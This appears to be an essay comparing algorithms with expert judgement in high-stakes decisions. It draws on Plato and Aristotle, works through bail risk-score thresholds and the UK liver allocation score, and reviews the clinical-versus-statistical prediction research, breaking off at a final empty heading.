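# Philosopher-kings and algorithms: who should make high-stakes decisions

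## Plato's philosopher-king and the question of who should decide

When the police arrest someone in the United States, a judge usually has to decide whether that person waits for trial at home or in jail. The hearing may last only a few minutes. In many courts the judge now has, along with the police report, a risk score, which is an estimate of how likely the person is to miss court or be arrested again before the trial. Suppose the score is low, but the judge is still uneasy after reading the file and seeing the defendant. If the procedure behind the score has predicted these outcomes better than judges do, it is hard to see why the unease should count for much. But the judge may also have noticed something that the procedure cannot take into account.

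The same conflict between algorithms and expert judgement arises in sentencing, medicine and lending. An algorithm here means any explicit or learned procedure that turns recorded facts about a case into a score, a recommendation or a decision. Expert judgement means a decision that a trained person reaches by weighing the case as a whole, without a fixed formula. The conflict is much older than computers. Plato and his pupil Aristotle argued over whether a wise person or a fixed rule should govern, using doctors and ships' pilots as test cases. Plato proposed the philosopher-king, a ruler who holds power because he or she knows what is good, and whose training has removed the wish to use power for private ends.

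### The argument of the *Republic*

Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC, is a conversation about justice with Socrates as its main speaker. In Book V, Socrates looks for the smallest change that would bring an actual city close to the just city he has described. He answers that either philosophers must become kings or the present kings must take up philosophy seriously. Until political power and philosophic intelligence are combined in the same people, he says, there will be "no cessation of troubles" for cities or for the human race (in Paul Shorey's 1930 translation). Socrates expects people to laugh at this proposal, but his friend Glaucon predicts that a crowd of respectable men will throw off their cloaks, grab the nearest weapon and charge at him.

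The argument behind the claim is spread over several books of the dialogue. Put in order, it runs:

1. Ruling is a skill, as navigation and medicine are.
2. The skill rests on knowledge of what is good.
3. Few people can acquire that knowledge.
4. People who lack a skill should put themselves in the hands of those who have it.
5. So the few who know what is good should rule.

Premise 4 is easy to pass over, because with doctors and pilots hardly anyone would dispute it.

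Plato supports premises 1 and 4 with a story about a ship. Adeimantus has objected that people who stay with philosophy too long turn into cranks, and that even the best of them are useless to the city. Socrates agrees that the best are useless but blames the city. He describes a shipmaster who is bigger and stronger than anyone else aboard but rather deaf, with poor eyesight and an equally poor grasp of navigation. The sailors fight over the helm. None of them has ever learned to steer, and they maintain that steering can't be taught; anyone who says it can risks his life. They drug the master or get him drunk, take over the ship and feast on its stores. They praise as a navigator whoever is best at persuading or forcing the master to give up the helm. They call the man who studies the seasons, the winds and the stars a star-gazer and a babbler. Shorey's notes identify the shipmaster with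 the Athenian people. Socrates adds that it is natural for a sick man, rich or poor, to go to the doctor's door, and for people who need government to go to the door of someone who knows how to govern.

The story makes a good case that being good at winning power differs from being good at using it, but it does much less to settle what power is for. A pilot knows how to reach a harbour, but the owner or the passengers have usually chosen which one. If ruling were like piloting in this respect too, experts would have a claim to run the state but not to choose its goals.

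Premise 2 is meant to close that gap. Plato's rulers know what to aim for as well as how to achieve it. In Book VI, Socrates says that a lawmaker needs a pattern of the just and the good to look to, as a painter looks to a model, and that a guardian without one is as good as blind. Admirers of expertise tend to forget that he also requires the philosophers to match everyone else in experience and virtue.

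In Book V, Plato explains this kind of knowledge by contrasting it with opinion. Some people run to every festival and love beautiful voices and colours, but don't grasp what beauty itself is. Plato says they have opinion, not knowledge, and compares their condition to dreaming, which he defines as mistaking a resemblance for the thing it resembles. He says the same holds for the just and the good. A person can recognise many just acts and still be unable to say what makes them just. A court makes a similar mistake when it treats an algorithm's prediction of re-arrest as a measure of crime, because re-arrest only resembles crime.

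Plato gives little argument for premise 3. Socrates suggests that few people can reach beauty itself, and Glaucon agrees. In a later dialogue, the *Statesman*, the main speaker asks whether a city of a thousand men could produce fifty masters of the art of ruling. His partner replies that it could not produce even that many first-rate players of draughts, a board game. This is a guess about how talent is distributed, based on a game with clear winners. Ruling has no comparable measure of success, so it is hard to know how one would count the people who have mastered it.

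The training takes decades. Children learn arithmetic and geometry through play, without compulsion. The city selects the most promising at about twenty and selects again among them at thirty. Those chosen spend five years on dialectic, the argument by question and answer that Plato ranks above all other studies, and then fifteen years in military commands and lesser offices, which test whether they hold steady under temptation. Those who pass do not see the good itself until they are fifty. From then on they take turns ruling, which they regard as a necessity, and spend the rest of their time on philosophy. Plato holds that a city is best run when its rulers are the people least eager to rule, and he allows them no private property.

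The philosopher-king has two separate qualifications, knowledge and having nothing to gain. People who argue for algorithms often claim both for them, saying that an algorithm's score is more accurate than a judge and isn't affected by concerns about re-election. These claims need different evidence. Even if both are true, they don't establish that the better decider has a right to decide for other people, which is a question of legitimacy.

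### The doctor who goes on a journey

Plato's *Statesman* (translated by Harold North Fowler, 1925) directly discusses what a wise ruler should do with written rules, a question the *Republic* says little about. In it, a visitor from the Greek city of Elea says that people classify governments by whether one man, a few or many rule, whether the rulers are rich or poor, whether the subjects consent, and whether there are written laws. He thinks none of these determines whether a government is a true one. A doctor who cuts and burns us is still a doctor even if we don't consent or he doesn't follow a book, provided that he works from knowledge and leaves us healthier. Likewise, the visitor argues, the only true government is one whose rulers really have the science of ruling.

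Young Socrates accepts nearly everything but finds government without laws "a hard saying". The Visitor replies that people and their actions differ and nothing in human life stays still, so no simple rule can lay down what is best for everyone at all times. Yet law is meant to do this, and he compares it to a stubborn and ignorant man who lets nobody act against his orders or question them, even if someone has thought of something better. Lawmakers use it because, like athletics trainers who set one exercise for a whole class, they cannot attend to each person separately and so prescribe what suits most. Nobody could sit beside every citizen for a lifetime and say what is right at each moment. Anyone with the science of ruling who could do so, the Visitor remarks, would hardly restrict himself by writing laws.

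The Visitor then compares a ruler with knowledge to a doctor who, expecting a long absence, writes out instructions for his patients in case they forget. The doctor returns early and finds that the weather has changed and another treatment would now be better. It would be ridiculous for him to insist on the old instructions because they are written down, and the same is true of the ruler and the laws. The Visitor mentions the usual reply, that a person who knows of something better than the old laws must first persuade the city, and grudgingly answers "perhaps". He says that a doctor who forces a patient into the better treatment has at least made no medical error.

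After defending expert judgement over rules, Plato imagines a city that replaces it with written rules. Its people have come to believe that doctors and captains abuse them at will, that doctors take bribes from a patient's relatives or enemies, and that captains abandon passengers ashore. An assembly where anyone may speak votes on how to treat the sick and sail ships, and has the results carved on tablets. Officials chosen by lot apply these rules, and at the end of each year courts punish every departure from them. Research becomes a crime, and Plato's account of it echoes the charges on which Athens tried the philosopher Socrates. Young Socrates thinks such a regime would destroy every art for good.

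But the Visitor says it would be worse if an official picked by lot, who knows nothing of medicine, set the tablets aside for money or to do a friend a favour. The rules came out of long experience and careful advice, so breaking them in ignorance does more damage than keeping them. The Visitor therefore ranks a knowing ruler who is free to depart from the rules first, strict obedience to the rules second, and an ignorant ruler who departs from them last. He concedes that in actual cities nobody grows up as plainly superior in body and mind as the ruler of a beehive, so people have to come together and write laws.

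The best and worst arrangements look the same from outside, because in both someone sets a rule aside and says that the case calls for it. The tyrant, as the Visitor describes him, makes the same claim as the wise ruler, that one must do what is best even against the written law, but he makes it out of desire and ignorance. A judge who releases a defendant despite a high risk score, or detains one despite a low score, makes a similar claim. The judge may be like the doctor who returns from a journey and changes his own prescription, or like the official who breaks a rule as a favour. That depends on what the judge knows, which a single decision doesn't show. To find out, one has to look at how such departures turn out over many cases.

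### Aristotle on law and equity

In *Politics*, Aristotle leans toward the rule of law. He writes in Book III that to want law to rule is to want God and reason alone to rule, whereas to want a man to rule is to add a beast, because passion distorts the minds of even the best rulers. Law, in Benjamin Jowett's translation, is "reason unaffected by desire". This moves the dispute away from knowledge, since an official might know the right decision and still not make it.

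Aristotle also attacks the comparison of rulers with doctors. A doctor has no motive to let friendship override medical reason, since he earns his fee by curing the patient, but people in office often act out of spite or partiality. If patients suspected that their enemies had bribed the doctor, they would rather take their treatment from a medical book. Plato had included the bribed doctor in the *Statesman* as a popular complaint. Aristotle treats such suspicion as normal in politics and as a reason to prefer written law.

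Aristotle does not think written rules cover everything. Among the arguments against relying on them, he reports that doctors in Egypt could change the prescribed treatment after the fourth day, and that a doctor who changed it sooner did so at his own risk. This is an early example of regulating overrides, which are human decisions that depart from what a rule or algorithm recommends. For cases the law does not cover, Aristotle wants officials trained by the law to decide as justly as they can. He generally prefers to have several officials decide, because a crowd is harder to corrupt than one man, just as a large body of water is harder to foul than a small one.

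Aristotle discusses what law misses more fully in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Book V, chapter 10. Law has to be stated in general terms, but on some matters no general statement is correct for every case. The lawmaker therefore writes for the usual case, knowing that the law will sometimes be wrong. Aristotle attributes these errors to the irregularity of human action, not to the law or the lawmaker. He defines equity as the correction of law where it falls short because of its generality. A judge who applies equity decides as the lawmaker would have decided had he been there and known the facts. Aristotle compares this to the flexible lead ruler that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to the shape of the stone.

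A score might add points for every missed court date, even when a defendant missed one because she was in hospital. Whoever wrote the rule wanted to catch people who run away, and would have made an exception for her if they had thought of such a case. A judge who disregards the points for that reason is practising equity. Discretion, the permitted freedom to depart from a rule or recommendation, may also let the judge disregard them because the defendant has a pleasant manner, but that would not be equity. Aristotle's judge is therefore less free than Plato's doctor, who revises his own instructions and answers only to the patient's health. The judge has to work out what somebody else was trying to achieve. Modern critics of algorithms draw heavily on equity when they defend human judgement.

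### Where an algorithm stands in the quarrel

Which of these arguments apply to an algorithm depends on what kind it is and what its defenders claim for it. The simplest kind is a point scale, which gives a number of points to each fact on a list. A clerk can add up the points on paper. A hypothetical scale for bail might give two points for a missed court date, one for being under twenty-three and three for another pending charge. A court then sets a threshold and takes a given action, such as detention, when a score is above it.

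To build a learned model, its makers collect many past cases whose outcomes they know and choose a target, the measurable outcome the model should predict. Instead of a person assigning points, a computer adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the past cases well. The result may combine hundreds of facts in ways that its makers find hard to explain. A language model is an AI system trained on text. It can read a case file as it stands and write an answer with reasons, so no one has to decide in advance which facts to include.

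A point scale is much like the doctor's sheet of instructions. The Visitor's complaints about law largely apply to it, as does Aristotle's account of why general rules give wrong results in some cases. But the argument for following law as the second-best option applies too. If a court's judges are not experts in the demanding sense, and sometimes depart from the rule for bad reasons, Plato would have them follow the scale.

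A learned model is also a fixed rule once training is over, but its defenders usually make the bolder claim that it knows better than any official, as a philosopher-king would. Part of the old case against rules is weaker against such a model. The Visitor thought law crude because nobody could sit beside each citizen all day, but a program can run on every case in the country at once and use far more detail than a trainer has about his class. His other point, that nothing human stays still, continues to apply. A model built from past years' cases is still a set of instructions written before the journey, and when policing or the economy changes, someone has to notice and write new ones. A language model can consider the hospital stay, which no point scale lists, but it is still unclear whether it can tell an exception the lawmaker would have wanted from one that merely sounds reasonable.

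Aristotle's point about desire is a reason to prefer a formula to an official who might take a bribe or favour a friend, but not a reason to trust the people behind the formula. The people who choose its target, set its threshold and sell it have interests of their own. Aristotle raises a parallel difficulty about law, which is that if the law favours the rich, or the many, rule by law is not much help.

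It also matters how the court uses the algorithm's output. The algorithm may advise, leaving the judge to see the score and decide, or it may decide, so that a score above the threshold settles the matter. Plato has a doctor for each arrangement, one whom patients seek out and one who treats patients against their will. The argument from skill is much easier to accept when the algorithm advises, since an adviser needs only better knowledge to be worth consulting. Those who want the algorithm to decide must also justify excluding the judge's knowledge, such as with evidence that judges' departures from the score make things worse on balance. Some arrangements, including that of the Egyptian doctors, fall between the two, and an algorithm that is meant only to advise decides in practice if judges always follow it.

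Plato had no way to show who possessed the science of ruling, and he admitted that no one stood out as the ruler of a hive does. A court today can at least test whether a risk score predicts missed court dates better than judges do by comparing the predictions with what happened, though the comparison is difficult because nobody learns whether a jailed defendant would have turned up. This test cannot settle how many people who would have returned anyway the court should keep in jail to prevent one missed date.

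## Prediction and value in a single decision

A bail decision combines a prediction with a judgement about what matters. To decide how many needless detentions to accept for each offence prevented, a court must first decide how bad an offence is compared with a needless month in jail, which is a value-laden question that facts alone don't settle.

### From a probability to a decision

Let p be the probability that a defendant will commit an offence if released. Let C_wrong be how much worse it is to detain someone who would not have offended than to release them, and let C_miss be how much worse it is to release someone who then offends than to detain them.

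If the court detains the defendant, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_wrong. If it releases the defendant, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Detention is the better choice when

(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_miss

Add p × C_wrong to both sides, divide by the sum of the two costs, and the condition becomes

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

The fraction on the right is the threshold. It depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other, so nobody has to measure how bad either one is on its own. A court that thinks the two mistakes equally bad should detain anyone whose risk is above 50%. If it thinks a needless detention is nine times as bad as the other mistake, the threshold rises to 90%.

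Suppose a court knows exactly how likely each of 1,000 defendants is to offend. The risk is 20% for 500 of them, 40% for 300 and 70% for 200. For simplicity, anyone who offends does so once. The table compares two courts, one that considers a needless detention half as bad as a missed offence and one that considers it twice as bad.

| | Needless detention half as bad | Needless detention twice as bad |
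|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| People detained | 500 | 200 |
| Detained needlessly | 240 | 60 |
| Offences by people released | 100 | 220 |

Both courts use the same predictions and differ only in whether they detain the 300 people with a 40% risk. Detaining them prevents 120 offences but also jails 180 people who would not have committed one. The courts could agree on every fact about these defendants and still disagree about whether preventing those offences justifies jailing the 180.

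But better predictions can shrink the disagreement. Suppose a new model could split those 300 people into 150 with a 10% risk and 150 with a 70% risk. Both courts would release everyone at 10% and detain everyone at 70%, so their different views about jail and crime would no longer affect who is released. People who expect predictions to improve a great deal therefore have some reason to worry less about the value question. It still matters whenever someone's risk falls between the thresholds that reasonable courts would choose.

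In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on algorithms in criminal courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) call the choice of a threshold a normative matter, not an empirical one. They ask whether a 20% or a 35% risk should count as high, and whether violent crimes should have a lower threshold than others. In the formula, a lower threshold for violence means a higher C_miss. They also note that tools in use have to turn a probability into a category such as "high risk". A judge who sees only the category is relying on someone else's cost ratio as well as the prediction.

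### What a measurable target leaves out

The formula takes p as given, but p is the probability of whatever outcome the model's makers chose to predict, and they can only choose outcomes that appear in past records. Those records often don't contain what people care about, so the makers use a proxy, a recorded outcome that stands in for it.

A well-known example from health care is ImpactPro, a product of the American company Optum that helps to select patients for a programme for people at high medical risk. *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) includes it among eight widely used systems, and compares what each is supposed to measure with what it actually predicts. The paper cites a 2019 study by Obermeyer and others, which found that ImpactPro predicted health costs, although the programme was concerned with health need. Costs are a poor proxy for need partly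 because people have unequal access to care. If two patients are equally ill and one of them can't get to a clinic, that patient runs up smaller bills and gets a lower score. A more accurate model of costs wouldn't help, because it would predict the smaller bills more reliably and still give that patient a lower score.

Some of the other systems predict human decisions. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps officials decide whether to investigate a family for child maltreatment, predicts whether a child will go into foster care or be reported several times within two years. Both outcomes depend on what neighbours report and what officials do about it, much as re-arrest depends on where the police patrol. Facebook's suicide-risk system predicted whether someone had assessed a person as high risk. A system that matched the assessors perfectly would repeat all their mistakes.

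The underlying question is whether a measurement captures what it is supposed to capture, which social scientists call validity. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) applies this idea to predictive tools and turns it into questions to ask when deciding whether to build one.

Some proxies are useful enough to justify their errors. In *The Limits of Data*, an essay for Issues in Science and Technology, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen discusses the legal alcohol limit for drivers. The law is meant to prevent impaired driving, but it sets a blood alcohol level of 0.08%, even though some people are impaired below that level and others are not impaired above it. Anyone with a breathalyser gets roughly the same result, whereas judging impairment directly takes skill that is hard to reproduce across a country.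 The limit trades some accuracy for that consistency, and every driver can find out what it is.

Even a perfect measure of offending would cover only one of a court's aims. As Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note, judges may also weigh deterrence and retribution. Suppose two people commit the same theft, and one is 22 and likely to steal again while the other is 60 and isn't. If prison were only for preventing further thefts by the same person, the older thief would have a strong claim to avoid it. A judge who believes that punishment should fit the crime would give both the same sentence, whatever the value of p. Deterrence depends on how other people respond to the sentence, which a prediction about the defendant doesn't measure.

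Dignity is harder to fit into the formula. Defendants awaiting trial have not been convicted, and one may think that a court wrongs them by jailing them because of what people with similar records did. A defender of the formula could respond by setting C_wrong very high, but at any finite value the formula still recommends detention if the risk is high enough. Anyone who thinks the defendant has a right against such treatment objects to making this trade-off at all, so raising C_wrong would not answer their objection.

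Choosing what to predict can also narrow the options a decision-maker considers. Wang and colleagues argue that prediction is better suited to incapacitation (locking people up so they can't offend) than to rehabilitation. A court that compares only detention with release may never consider helping defendants get to their hearings, which could be cheaper and kinder than either.

Finally, people adapt to a measure once something depends on it, which is often called Goodhart's law. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment used in American courts, includes a question on whether defendants agree that some people must be treated roughly to send them a message. It is easy to guess which answer is better for the defendant. Borrowers take out shop credit cards to improve their credit scores, which doesn't make them any more able to repay a loan. Wang and colleagues point out that the people who gain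 are those who know how the system works, so the errors aren't random. Adaptation is harmless, or even welcome, when the only way to improve the measure is to improve the thing it measures. Paying bills on time may be an example.

A measure can change what it measures. *Objectivity Laundering*, an extract from Nguyen's book *The Score* (2026), describes how professional tasters score wine without food, because food would make the scores vary too much. High scores sell wine, so many winemakers now produce bold, fruity wines that do well in tastings but add little to a meal. A measure can also change the people who use it. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen uses the title term for cases where someone with rich and subtle values adopts a simplified version of them, such as a step count or a grade average, and it comes to dominate their reasoning. The same could happen to an agency that has to report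 its re-arrest rate every year.

### The liver score

Organ allocation makes value choices hard to avoid, because a liver that goes to one patient can't go to another. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, reports that before 2018 the country offered livers from deceased donors to transplant centres by geographic zone, and estimated need determined who came first within each centre. The National Liver Offering Scheme replaced this with a national system that ranks most patients by a Transplant Benefit Score. The score combines predictions from two statistical models, one for survival on the waiting list and one for survival after a transplant. There are separate versions for patients with and without liver cancer. According to NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body in charge of the scheme, the inputs include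 blood measurements, kidney support and the size and number of any tumours.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the scheme's aims as gaining more years of life from the available livers and reducing deaths on the waiting list. Few people would object to either aim, but "years of life gained" doesn't specify how far into the future to count, and that choice can change which of two patients ranks higher.

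In an invented case, a 30-year-old can expect to live 4 of the next 5 years without a transplant and 4.8 with one, while a 62-year-old can expect 2 without and 4.3 with. If the formula counts only those five years, the older patient comes first, because he or she gains 2.3 years and the younger one gains 0.8. Over their whole lifetimes, a transplant would take the younger patient from 10 further years to 40 and the older one from 2 to 14. If the formula counts all of those years, the younger patient comes first, with a gain of 30 years compared with 12. The medical predictions are consistent with each other, and the order changes only because benefit is defined differently.

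Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024) report in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK* that donor livers shifted from younger patients to older ones after the real score was introduced. Death rates became equal across the age range, and fewer people died in the short term while waiting. Someone who thinks patients of every age have an equal claim not to die on the list can regard this as a success rather than a malfunction, but it can also be regarded as an injustice to the younger patients who lost priority, if people who have had 30 years should come before people who have had 60.

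The formula has changed since. NHS Blood and Transplant updated its estimates in October 2022. In May 2023, after two committees discussed the change, it set the effect of being a hospital inpatient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, although the analysis had found this factor statistically significant. A committee can evidently remove a predictive factor from the score. British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025) invited patients to contribute to a review of whether the scheme should continue in its current form, because the scheme had drawn concerns as well as praise. The review presented draft recommendations in September 2025 at webinars advertised in PSC Support's *NLOS* notice. The review has since finished, and NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* announced that implementation would follow.

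### The case against predictive optimization

Wang and colleagues call this kind of system predictive optimization. It uses machine learning to predict a future outcome for an individual and then makes a decision about that person based on the prediction. The definition excludes programs that apply hand-written welfare rules and programs that learn to grade essays from teachers' marks. The researchers searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples and studied eight of them closely. They argue that such systems don't deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that their developers advertise.

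Three of Wang and colleagues' seven objections are that the target can differ from the real concern, that people adapt to measures, and that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. On the third, they found no real case that works like deciding whether to carry an umbrella, a comparison defenders of prediction have used for some policy problems. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so a forecast is all you need. But a student may be likely to drop out because she is struggling or because her family is moving to another city, and extra tutoring helps only if she is struggling. Setting a higher bail because a defendant seems likely to reoffend can make reoffending more likely. The threshold formula has the same weakness, since it assumes that acting prevents the harm and causes no later harm.

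Past data can mislead in other ways. One hospital model predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma. Their risk was lower only because doctors had sent them to intensive care, where they got better treatment. People may also use a model in a place unlike the one its data came from. The Public Safety Assessment, a point scale for bail, drew on 1.5 million cases, but in some places that use it, the rate of violent reoffending is less than a tenth of the rate in those cases. If a defendant's estimated risk of 40% were really 4%, the court in the left-hand column of the table above would be jailing people whose risk is far below its own threshold.

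The authors also argue that social outcomes are hard to predict, that adjusting the algorithm can't remove the causes of differences in a system's performance between groups, and that proper appeals would use up much of the money automation saves. In the Netherlands, a welfare-fraud system wrongly accused 30,000 parents, who had little ability to correct the data about them, and the government eventually resigned over it.

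Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that predictive optimization is presumptively illegitimate, meaning that developers and agencies should have to show that a system avoids the seven flaws before using it on people. At present, critics have to show that a system does harm. Wang and colleagues don't think every use is wrong, and they aren't worried about a travel agency predicting who might want a holiday. They also suggest alternatives, including simpler formulas that people can inspect and, for scarce goods such as research grants, a lottery among everyone who meets a minimum standard, though they doubt that a lottery would suit bail.

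The evidence is stronger for some systems than for others. The eight systems aren't a random sample, because the authors chose them for their high stakes, widespread use and adequate documentation. For Velogica, a life insurance tool, the evidence for all seven flaws is partial or circumstantial. The authors plausibly attribute such gaps largely to secrecy and a shortage of research, but those objections are still less well supported than the ones against COMPAS.

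The more serious difficulty is that judges, doctors and welfare officers use proxies too, without stating them. A doctor choosing patients for extra care may go by who turns up most often, which misses patients who can't get to the clinic, just as health costs do. Wang and colleagues make much of this reply themselves, describing human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, in that nobody has to say even roughly what the goals are. Written rules have their own problems, since officials often pick the categories by intuition and never test whether they work. A stated proxy can at least be examined, which is how Obermeyer and others found the fault in the cost target, and the same study would be much harder to run on a doctor's hunch.

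However, a doctor who notices that a patient's bills are low because he keeps missing appointments can drop the proxy on the spot, and a model trained on costs can't. A bad target also produces the same error in every case the system handles, whereas doctors don't all have the same blind spot. How often people notice such problems is an empirical question, and showing that a tool falls short of its advertising doesn't answer it. Even a tool that meets none of its advertised claims could do better than the person it would replace. I think the critics could accept this point, judging by their own remark that a system may be legitimate if the alternatives are worse.

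### Values laundering

Critics also object to how algorithms present the choices built into them. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, considers decisions on which reasonable people disagree even when they accept the same science, such as how to balance drug safety against patients' access to new drugs. An AI system presented as resolving such a question without human participation risks what he calls "values laundering", or hiding a normative choice behind an appearance of neutrality.

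Nguyen calls much the same practice objectivity laundering and describes two ways of doing it. One is to hide the value choice in a calculation. In 1948, a cost-benefit analysis for the US National Park Service put the recreational value of a visit at 12.5 cents per person per day. Somebody had to make that number up, but once it was combined with projected profits and other sums, the total looked like a finding. A bail tool's "high risk" label hides its cost ratio in the same way. The other way is to replace a complicated quality with a simpler one that is objective. Weight is easy to measure, but treating weight loss as health is a value choice. Using health costs to measure health need is another example, since the bills themselves were objective.

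Showing that an algorithm contains values isn't enough to support the charge of laundering. *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023) defines a system as neutral if no values other than its own aim affect its results. A search engine that aims at relevance, for instance, would not be neutral if its owner's financial interests affected the results. The paper argues that most of the powerful systems now in use can't be neutral in this sense, and that neutrality is neither good nor bad in itself, because the important questions are which values play a role and what that role is. On this view, the liver score can be criticized for the values it contains. But a committee has debated its factors in a public scheme and patients have had a chance to comment, so the charge of laundering is weaker there than against a company that keeps its model secret.

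People also launder values. Caputo notes that scientific advisers have been accused of this, and that rules requiring officials to give their true reasons have limited effect because their actual reasoning is hard to observe. A judge who calls a defendant "too dangerous to release" combines an estimate of risk with a view about how much risk is too much, without stating either.

Caputo would have AI systems lay out the trade-off and show how a conclusion changes under different assumptions. For bail, that could simply mean publishing the table of 1,000 defendants, with 240 needless detentions and 100 offences in one column, and 60 needless detentions and 220 offences in the other. Someone with the authority to decide how much each kind of error matters would still have to choose a column, and could no longer attribute that choice to the algorithm.

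## Accuracy: formulas and experts in medicine

The simplest argument for handing decisions to algorithms rests on accuracy:

1. Whoever predicts better should make the decision.
2. Formulas predict better than experts.
3. So formulas should make the decision.

A formula here means an algorithm, such as a point scale, that combines the facts of a case using fixed weights. Premise 1 is Plato's claim about doctors and pilots, but with skill at prediction replacing knowledge of the good. It can't hold everywhere, because a prediction doesn't settle how bad each kind of mistake is. The premise is most plausible in medicine, where doctor and patient usually want the same thing and a diagnosis is often plainly right or wrong. Researchers have also spent more than seventy years testing premise 2 on doctors and psychologists.

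The philosophers Bishop and Trout think experts making high-stakes judgements would often do better to ignore most of the evidence and not rely on their long experience. They write that experts should sometimes defer to a "simple formula that a smart 8-year-old could solve", but add that discovering the formula takes some expertise.

### Meehl and the studies that followed

The psychologist Paul Meehl opened the modern debate in 1954 with his book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He reviewed about 20 studies that compared expert judgement, which he called clinical prediction, with formulas, which he called statistical prediction. The experts, mostly clinical psychologists, had tried to forecast outcomes such as academic success, violence and return to crime. The formulas used only part of the information the experts had, but were more accurate in almost every study.

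This account of Meehl's review comes from *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had expected to disagree. Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgement, while Klein had spent much of his on experts who perform well, such as fire commanders.

By 1996 the literature was much larger. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl) counted 136 studies and concluded that the formula was almost always at least as good as the expert. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled the results of many studies in a meta-analysis and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and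 experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. Aegisdottir (2006) covered 67 studies in mental health and found a 13% advantage for statistical methods in the strictest sample.

Roughly half the studies in the 2000 analysis ended near a tie. Premise 2 is too strong if it means that a formula will beat the expert at any given task. The evidence supports the weaker claim that a formula is seldom much worse. That may be enough for a hospital that wants to save its doctors' time, since it can choose the cheaper method when the two are about equally accurate. It is less helpful to someone who wants to take a decision away from doctors because they get it wrong.

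### Why a crude formula can beat a committee

A formula often keeps its advantage over experts even without carefully chosen statistical weights, as the University of Oregon psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. He studied 111 graduate students whom his department had admitted in the 1960s and whom its teachers later rated. He tried to predict the ratings from an entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. A correlation of 0 means that the predictions don't track the outcomes at all, and 1 means that they line up perfectly. The admissions committee's own assessments had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings. A formula with statistically chosen weights reached 0.38 when Dawes tested it on students whose data hadn't been used to set the weights. When he put the three facts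 on a common scale and gave them equal weight, the correlation was 0.48.

The comparison has limitations. Dawes could use the committee's assessments for only 23 of the students because its rating scale had changed. Everyone in the sample had also been admitted, so the data don't show how the applicants the committee rated lowest would have done, which makes its judgment look less accurate than it was. A correlation of 0.48 still leaves about 77% of the variation in the ratings unexplained (1 − 0.48²). Dawes remarks that when both correlations are low, psychologists tend to blame the formula's poor result on the method but the experts' poor result on the study's choice of experts.

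His explanation is that people are good at choosing what to look at and bad at combining it. He cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system, all of whom died. Expert doctors examined biopsies, recorded features of each one and rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did predict survival once a statistical model combined them.

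Part of the problem is noise, which is unwanted variation between decisions on the same case. As Kahneman and Klein point out, experts who see the same file twice often reach different conclusions. A little algebra shows how much this can cost. Suppose a doctor's predictions consist of a steady policy plus random variation. Let r be the correlation the policy alone would have with the outcome, and let s be the policy's share of the variance in the doctor's predictions. The correlation between the doctor's actual predictions and the outcome is then

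r × √s

If r and s are both 0.5, the correlation falls to about 0.35. A formula that copied the doctor's policy and left out the variation would reach 0.5, even though everything in it came from the doctor.

In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He estimated how much weight each clinician gave to each of the test's 11 scales, then used those weights to predict new cases. According to Dawes, the model was more accurate than the clinician it was based on for 26 of the 29 clinicians. This is the result we would expect if clinicians' departures from their usual weights were unrelated to the truth. If those departures had mostly made their judgments more accurate, the clinicians would have beaten their own models.

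Dawes knew of one published exception. In a study by Libby, 43 loan officers predicted which of 60 companies would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time, slightly more often than models of their own judgments, which were right 72% of the time. But when Goldberg reanalysed the data after rescaling some skewed financial ratios, 72% of the models beat their officers. The exception therefore seems to depend on how the data are prepared, although Libby's officers may also have been more skilled than Goldberg's clinicians.

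### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts, from a professor's habits, that he will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight. Anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore the formula, even if its record is much better than their own.

A broken leg is a good reason to override a formula's prediction that someone will go to the cinema, because anyone can check the injury and its effect on the trip is obvious without statistics. A doctor's reasons for departing from a formula are usually weaker. The patient may "look unwell" or remind the doctor of someone who did badly.

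Improving on a good formula by making exceptions is also surprisingly hard, even for a doctor with real skill at spotting its errors. Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question about 1,000 patients and gets 800 right, and a doctor reverses its answer for 100 of them. If the doctor picked those 100 at random, the formula would have been wrong about roughly 20. A skilled doctor might pick 100 that include 30 wrong answers. Reversing them all would correct 30 mistakes but create 70 new ones, so the total would fall from 800 right to 760. The exceptions improve the results only if the formula is wrong in more than half of them.

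Doctors can still be right to make exceptions. If 60 of the 100 answers the doctor overruled had been wrong, the total would have risen to 820. The benefit depends on whether doctors can tell a broken leg from a hunch, which can be tested in trials that let them overrule an algorithm.

### When expert intuition deserves trust

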